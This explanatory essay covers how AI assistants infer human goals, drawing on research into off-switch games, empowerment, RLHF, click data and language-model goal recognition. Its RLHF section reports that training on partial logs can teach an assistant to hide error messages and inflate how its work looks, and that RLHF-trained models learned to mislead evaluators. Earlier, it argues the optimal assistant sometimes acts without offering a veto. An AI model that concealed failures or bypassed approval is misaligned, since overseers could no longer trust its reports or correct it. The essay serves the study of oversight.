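The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, someone wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant has code for the job and knows only whether that code was written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

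| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can't tell which code it has. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 from agreeing, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 expects 2, so they agree. The overall average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the person still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best pair of policies therefore includes an assistant that sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to refuse, even though it wants exactly what the person wants.

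An assistant can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person does. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the example, with three operating systems. If the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always defer. If the person knows the full number, the assistant should run one kind of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because the assistant and the person can now avoid the worst outcome without giving up the good ones.

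In the first example, the assistant could say which code it has. The person would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that deferring is always among the best policies when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can make it defer less.

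They don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about. For example, someone might accept a lower average payoff in return for always having the final say, and the assistant would need to know that.

### When is a question worth asking?

In the tea tin example, asking "Do you still want this?" is worth the same as offering a veto, because the assistant has only two options. The value of the question is how much the answer improves the assistant's decision on average. The table shows how this value falls as the assistant becomes more confident.

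| Probability that the person wants the tin gone | Value of acting without asking | Gain from a reliable answer | Gain if 10% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gain in the bottom right corner is zero because even after a "yes", the assistant would still think the person probably wants the tin gone and would throw it out. Questions also take up people's time and attention. If we subtract 1.5 from each gain to account for the interruption, the assistant should ask at 0.6 but not at 0.95. At 0.8 it should ask only if it can trust the answer.

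An assistant can also learn things by asking that it can't learn from behaviour. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot that started out too confident built the wrong shape no matter where the person put their block, though one spoken answer would have been enough to settle which shape the person wanted.

Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should switch off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a sofa cushion. It would hardly ever do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. The best assistant will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when it isn't certain. People are more likely to judge a small step correctly than a long plan, but dividing a plan into small steps means more questions. Some steps are also too small to judge. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post gives the example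 of approving the individual bits that a computer sends over the internet.

The calculation has the same weakness as deference, because the assistant uses its own probabilities to decide whether to ask, and so asks too little when it is confidently wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 when the evidence supports 0.6, it expects to gain nothing from asking someone who is right 90% of the time, when it would actually gain 3. Asking a few questions regardless of their calculated value would help, much as Milli and colleagues' robot obeys ten orders before it relies on its own estimates.

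### Helping before the goal is clear

Instead of interrupting or waiting, an assistant can sometimes give help that is useful for several goals. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the person wanting tea and 0.6 to their wanting instant coffee. Boiling the kettle would save them two steps either way. Fetching the tea tin would save four steps if they want tea and none if they want coffee, an average of 1.6. The assistant should therefore start with the kettle, and fetch the tin first only if the probability of tea rises above 0.5.

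*Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested this rule in simulated buildings with locked rooms. An actor had to find keys and open doors to reach one of two to six possible destinations. A helper watched and could fetch keys or open doors in advance. It updated its probabilities for the destinations as the actor moved and chose whichever job would save the actor the most steps on average.

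Without help, the actor took 40 steps on average. The new helper saved 13.7 of them. A helper that committed to a destination once that destination's probability passed a threshold saved 12.0, and one that committed after six of the actor's moves saved 9.9. Neither of these two could switch destinations after committing. A helper that treated every destination as equally likely throughout saved 10.1, so most of the new helper's benefit came from choosing help that suited many destinations.

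Shen and colleagues then made the actor move at random some of the time. The table shows the actor's total steps, so lower numbers are better.

| Share of random moves | No help | Weighs all destinations by probability | Treats all as equally likely | Commits at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| 20% | 75.3 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 59.6 |
| 40% | 112.5 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
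| 50% | 143.8 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

Shen and colleagues say that their helper did best at every noise level, but the threshold rule did slightly better at 40% noise. The threshold rule also did slightly better in the first test when there were only two destinations, because committing early is less risky when there are fewer wrong destinations to choose. When the actor was erratic, using goal recognition was little better than ignoring it.

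The threshold was also very low, only 0.05 above an even split between the destinations, so with five destinations the rival committed permanently at a probability of 0.25. A stricter threshold, or a rule that let it switch destinations later, might have done better. The helper could also walk through walls, and its effort was not counted against it, whereas an assistant that fetches the wrong tin in a real kitchen also gets in the way.

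### Keeping the person's options open

An assistant can go further and do without a list of goals altogether. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that it should increase the person's ability to control what happens, whatever they want to do with that ability. Their measure of control is called empowerment:

empowerment = the highest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state that results

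Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can make four drinks has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant unlocks a cupboard that lets them make four more, they have 3 bits. The assistant doesn't have to work out which drink they want, so it needs neither a prior over goals nor a value for β, but it does need to know what the person can do.

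Empowerment is hard to calculate when there are many possible states, so Du and colleagues used a substitute that measures how widely outcomes vary when the person acts at random. Their assistant avoided some of the failures of goal inference when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the list of candidates. In a test with people steering a simulated lunar lander, it also helped keep the craft controllable without being given their intended landing site.

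In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to estimate empowerment, or how strongly a person's actions affect later states. This let them use empowerment in larger environments, including Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Their method outperformed earlier ones. They also proved a link between empowerment and reward, but the proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly, and the method relies partly on this assumption to avoid inferring a goal.

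A 2025 study, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Its assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a test, 18 participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time, although it made fewer suggestions.

More options aren't always better, however. Beth took a longer route to the vegetarian cafe to avoid the doughnut shop, and an assistant that opened a short cut past the shop would undo her plan. Similarly, the person in Kőszegi and Rabin's example who shares only to avoid guilt would be happier without the opportunity to share. Locking the bleach cupboard reduces a toddler's empowerment, but a sensible assistant would leave it locked.

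Empowerment also counts states that nobody cares about. Giving someone eight ways to arrange the teaspoons could add up to 3 bits, three times as much as doubling the number of drinks they could make. In a home with several people, giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found in simulations that an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could greatly reduce someone else's.

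Finishing most tasks also rules out some options. Once the water is poured onto the teabag, that cup can't be used for coffee, so an assistant that aimed only to keep both drinks possible would never pour. When the assistant is fairly sure that the person wants tea, it should make the tea.

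## Do the limits also bind systems trained on ratings, clicks and conversation?

Rating, clicking and talking are all behaviour, so a system that learns from them still has to assume how they relate to what the person wants. Most AI assistants in use today have not learned by watching people do physical tasks such as making tea. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings, in which people pick the better of two answers. News feeds learn from what people click, and anyone can tell a chatbot what they want.

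### A rating is a choice between two options

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often starts with comparisons. A person sees two answers and chooses one. From many such choices, a program learns a reward function that gives each answer a score, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. To turn choices into scores, the program needs to know how likely a person is to choose answer A over answer B. The standard formula goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

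Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the Boltzmann-rational formula for someone with only two options. At β = 1, people choose the better answer about 73% of the time when the gap between the two is 1. As before, a wrong β only rescales the gaps the program infers.

Ratings avoid some of the difficulties of watching people act. The two options are on the screen, so the program is less likely to be wrong about what the person was choosing between. The rater also doesn't have to plan a route or remember which key opens which door. If people follow the formula and β is known, unlimited comparisons determine the total value of every possible course of events, apart from a constant added to all of them, and that is enough to find the best policy.

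Comparing finished outcomes also removes one of the ambiguities in Skalse and Abate's work. The walker on the slippery grid couldn't control where they landed, so their steps didn't show which landing they preferred, but a rater can compare two landings directly. Designers can also ask about situations that have never come up. Someone who compares "the robot brings you tea" with "you make the tea yourself" will probably reveal whether they want the tea or enjoy making it, which years of watching them in the old kitchen couldn't show.

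The problem of separating goals from mistakes remains when a program learns from ratings. Suppose raters score an answer 1 point higher if it sounds confident. If a wrong answer is otherwise worth 0 and a right one 1, a confident wrong answer ties with a hesitant right one, and more ratings only strengthen the program's estimate that the two are equally good. The raters may like a confident tone for its own sake, or it may mislead them. Both explanations fit the same ratings, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies here too.

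Ratings also pose their own difficulty because developers usually pool them from many people. If 60% of raters strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones, the formula with β = 1 gives short answers an advantage of only 0.4, as it would for one person with a mild preference.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A chatbot that can browse the web or run programs does much of its work out of sight. Lang and colleagues study what happens when people rate such work from an incomplete record. In their main example, the raters see only the log of an assistant that installs drivers for a graphics card and then turns to CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The assistant can stop, try to install CUDA in the normal way, or try with a command that hides any error messages.

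Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth 10 more. A failure that shows in the log subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. The log looks the same whether the assistant hid a failure or stopped after the drivers, so a rater who sees that log has to guess which happened. The table shows how much this guess matters, where "suspicion" is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure.

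| What the assistant does about CUDA | True value, 50% chance of success | Value to a rater with suspicion 0.5 | True value, 10% chance of success | Value to a rater with suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the assistant should try to install it and show any errors. But RLHF maximises how good the record looks to the rater, so it trains the assistant to hide them, even though the rater already thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better than showing them unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 0.83.

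Making raters more suspicious doesn't always improve the assistant. If an attempt to install CUDA has only a 10% chance of working, the assistant should stop. But stopping produces a short log, which a very suspicious rater dislikes, so RLHF trains the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, where the rater can see it.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, though neither requires the assistant to intend to deceive anyone. They prove that RLHF must produce at least one of the two when the best policy doesn't look best to the raters and what the raters see depends only on what happened. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward function.

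There is also evidence from real training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on a perfect reward, based on the correct answers. It gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, its explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

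### Modelling what the rater believes

One remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the behaviour model, so that it treats ratings as based on what people believe happened. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated cases, including the two in the table, and the program found the best policy in three of them. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case didn't determine what the raters valued.

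The same ambiguity explains the failure. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is identical whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If raters think the two cases are equally likely, their ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If that average is 10, both kinds could be worth 10, or a success without hiding could be worth 0 and a success with hiding 20. A program that picked the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the raters. Lang and colleagues prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is more encouraging than most results on wrong behaviour models, but it depends on knowing almost exactly what the raters believe.

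Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, relax that requirement. They doubt that people form beliefs about every detail of what an AI system did, so they describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The example comes from a 2017 experiment where evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. A program with a model of this mistaken belief could attribute the high rating to grasping.

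Even then, raters' beliefs have to vary enough to separate the things they value. Suppose people want tea that is both hot and strong, and they judge it from photographs. If they believe every cup they see is either hot and strong or cold and weak, their ratings show only how much they value the two features together. Their rating of a cup they believed to be strong but cold would show how much they value each one. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition. They also suggest using large AI models to work out what raters believe, but haven't tested this.

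The program can also be wrong about the effects of actions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how this error leads the program to false beliefs about what happened, and then to a wrong reward function. It assumes that the raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

### What people click and what they say they want

A click takes almost no effort, so it can be weak evidence of what someone values. Suppose a person clicks on 30% of the posts they value and 30% of the posts that merely catch their eye. A click then gives no information about which kind of post it was. If the feed's behaviour model assumes that they click on only 5% of the posts they don't value, each click multiplies the model's odds that they value such posts by six, and three clicks on similar posts raise even odds to 216 to one. This is the same mistake as with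 the kettle habit, but a feed can collect enough clicks to make it in an afternoon.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared clicks with stated preferences among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants spent one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and could interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't interact with those sources significantly more.

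In a later interview, each participant chose an imaginary user and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by the interaction they originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds had less in common with that ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants also put more trustworthy sources at the top, while mixing political viewpoints about as much. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had brought an unwanted flood of them.

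The study is too small and selective to show how common such gaps are. The final sample was 20 people, and the researchers left out four who showed no gap. They also defined a gap loosely, as interacting with a low-quality post and then giving that kind of content one coin or none. Participants had ten coins to divide among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so someone who divided them almost evenly could count as having a gap. No participant used a feed built from their stated preferences, so the study can't show whether people would be happier with one.

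Inferring people's goals from what they say they want also requires a model of their behaviour. Someone may give coins to science posts because they want to read them, because they wish they were the sort of person who did, or because a researcher will see the answer. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer. But this changes the question, since what people think someone else should see may differ from what they want to see themselves.

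Neither clicks nor survey answers are always better evidence of what someone wants. Clicks don't show that a smoker wishes they could stop, while a survey may not show how much someone enjoys celebrity gossip. A service that combines them has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### Language models as goal recognisers

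Language models could help with all of this because they have already learned a great deal about people from text. Researchers can also use them to infer goals directly. Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models, without examples or special training, on the same problems as the landmark method, which counts how many of a goal's necessary steps the person has completed. The problems came from four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and running a dock with robots.

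Each language model received the rules of the domain, a list of possible goals and some of the actions. It had to assign each goal a probability and return the most likely goal, or all the goals that tied for most likely. The table shows how often the returned goals included the true one. The last two columns instead show precision, which gives only partial credit for a tie.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 30% | 50% | 100% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
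|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 99% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 97% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 79% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

The scores in the first column make the language models look better than they were. Given a tenth of the actions, GPT-5.4 returned 4.6 goals on average, and picking that many at random would include the right one about a third of the time. The landmark method returned only 1.3 goals, and its precision was well above that of every language model until the full record was available.

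GPT-4o inferred goals about as well from 10% of the actions as from all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on what it already knew about such tasks and failed to combine the evidence as it accumulated. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did worse with 30% of the actions than with 10%, partly because they returned fewer goals.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more, producing about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The instructions also required the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason first had to give them immediately. More capable models have come out since, and the test doesn't show how well they would do, or how well GPT-5.4 would have done if it had reasoned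 for longer.

The instructions also left out the possibility that some of the person's actions might be missing. When a block seemed to move without anyone picking it up, some models ignored the problem, while Qwen sometimes responded that the sequence was impossible and gave no answer. The landmark method avoids this difficulty because it only counts the steps in the record. An observer has to make an assumption about whether the record is complete, and these instructions left that assumption to each model.

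### Guessing intentions from a screen

Planning domains have well-defined lists of goals, unlike a working day at a computer. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of screen activity, mostly from students, and divided it into 28,528 events. A model was given the previous five minutes of activity and had to predict whether the person was about to ask an AI system for help, and then what kind of help they wanted.

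Without extra training, the best model got the timing right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best score for the kind of help was 38%. In the recordings, 35% of requests were for finding information, so always guessing this would have scored nearly as well if the test had a similar mix. Training a small model on 741 real examples raised its scores to 74% for timing and 42% for the kind of help. Training it on the same number of examples generated by a language model raised them to only 62% and 35%.

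These scores measure whether a model can predict a request for help, which is not quite the same as recognising a need for it. Someone who struggled for an hour without asking counts as not needing help, and someone who asked out of habit counts as needing it. An assistant trained on this record would learn people's habits of asking for help along with their needs.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar problem for phones. A model has to divide a stream of taps and swipes into separate intentions, such as ordering a latte without ice, and describe each one. Of the 72,511 intentions in the dataset, about 13,000 come from 90 people who typed in what they were doing when they switched apps. AI models generated the rest. All the test data came from the 90 people.

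The main score is cosine similarity, which compares the meaning of the model's description with the user's own. A score of 1 means the meanings are identical, but 0.5 doesn't mean half the descriptions were right. Models without special training scored between 0.11 and 0.32, and the best trained model scored 0.50. Two of the trained models divided the stream perfectly, but this may have been easy to learn, since switching apps prompted users to type in an intention. Predicting what the user would do next was harder. The best trained model chose the right category 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the best model without special training.

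Knowing the individual helps with both kinds of problem. In ProAgentBench, giving models an organised record of a person's past behaviour raised their overall score for the kind of help from 31% to 40%. Someone who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison or the history of the idea. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can look up what the same person meant on earlier occasions. The system did better when it decided case by case whether to look than when it always or never did. Like GRAIL, it needs earlier examples that somebody has labelled with the right intention.

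### Telling the assistant

People can also state their goals, which saves an assistant much of this work. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a single instruction adds. A person and a robot work together in a maze to reach one of four coloured gems, and an observer has to work out which one. At the start, the person might say, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

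The observer applies Bayes' rule to words as well as actions. For each gem, it works out a plan for the pair, identifies the actions the robot would need to take, and uses GPT-3 to estimate how likely the person would be to use those words to request them. In one maze, all four gems started out about equally likely without the instruction. The request for the blue door made the yellow and blue gems more likely, because both were nearer to that door. The pair's later movements showed which of the two was the goal.

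The researchers also showed the scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The instructions helped both people and the model reach a conclusion sooner and with less uncertainty. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. But the model assumed that the pair was Boltzmann-rational and that the person asked only for things the plan required. Somebody who asked for the wrong door or was being polite would have misled it.

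Even a plain statement can fail to correct an assistant that has already drawn the wrong conclusion. After twenty mornings of watching the kettle habit, the assistant put the odds at about 80 trillion to one in favour of the coffee drinker wanting tea. Suppose the person now says, "I'd like coffee, please", and the assistant's model treats this request as 19 times likelier from someone who wants coffee than from someone who wants tea. The odds in favour of tea fall only to about four trillion to one, so the assistant goes on making tea. A sensible designer would let the request override the calculation, but that means trusting what people say over what the behaviour model infers from their actions.

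### Assumptions inside a trained model

A language model can replace the behaviour model. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a structure together, each with a private picture of how it should look from their own side. For each picture the person might have, a language model predicts what they would do, then judges how well this matches what they did. The robot uses these judgments in Bayes' rule in place of the usual Boltzmann formula. In a pilot with only five graduate students, pairs needed fewer steps and people trusted the robot more than with a version that left out this inference.

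The approach has an advantage over a formula because a language model learns from more than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't supply the assumptions needed to separate goals from mistakes, but people also write about why they do things, such as when they apologise, make excuses or regret their choices. Someone who writes "I went to the old spot out of habit" is explaining that going there was a mistake and not their goal. A model trained on many sentences like that could suggest habit as an explanation for the morning reach, even though no designer had listed habits as a possibility. That suggestion would still depend on people usually describing their own motives correctly.

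So these priors probably supply many of the missing assumptions, but they also make those assumptions hard to inspect. A designer who sets β to 2 can see, test and change that number, whereas nothing in Mangalindan and colleagues' robot corresponds to β. The robot has a separate program that checks whether each move is physically possible, but none that checks whether the language model is right about people.

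A language model that simulates a user can be wrong about real users in ways that are easy to miss. Tang and colleagues had a language model choose, from the times of events in their recordings, when a person would turn to an AI system. Real people's requests came in bursts with long gaps between them and scored 0.79 on a scale where higher numbers mean more clustering. The simulated person's requests were much more evenly spaced and scored 0.17.

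A model's explanations don't reliably reveal its assumptions either. In Gusmão and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted the probabilities it had just given. One explanation was that none of the possible goals mentioned a particular block, when several did. A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes as it should. For the coffee drinker, a tester could describe the same twenty mornings twice, mentioning in only one version that the kettle stands where the coffee machine used to be. If the model gives tea the same probability both times, it isn't taking the habit into account.
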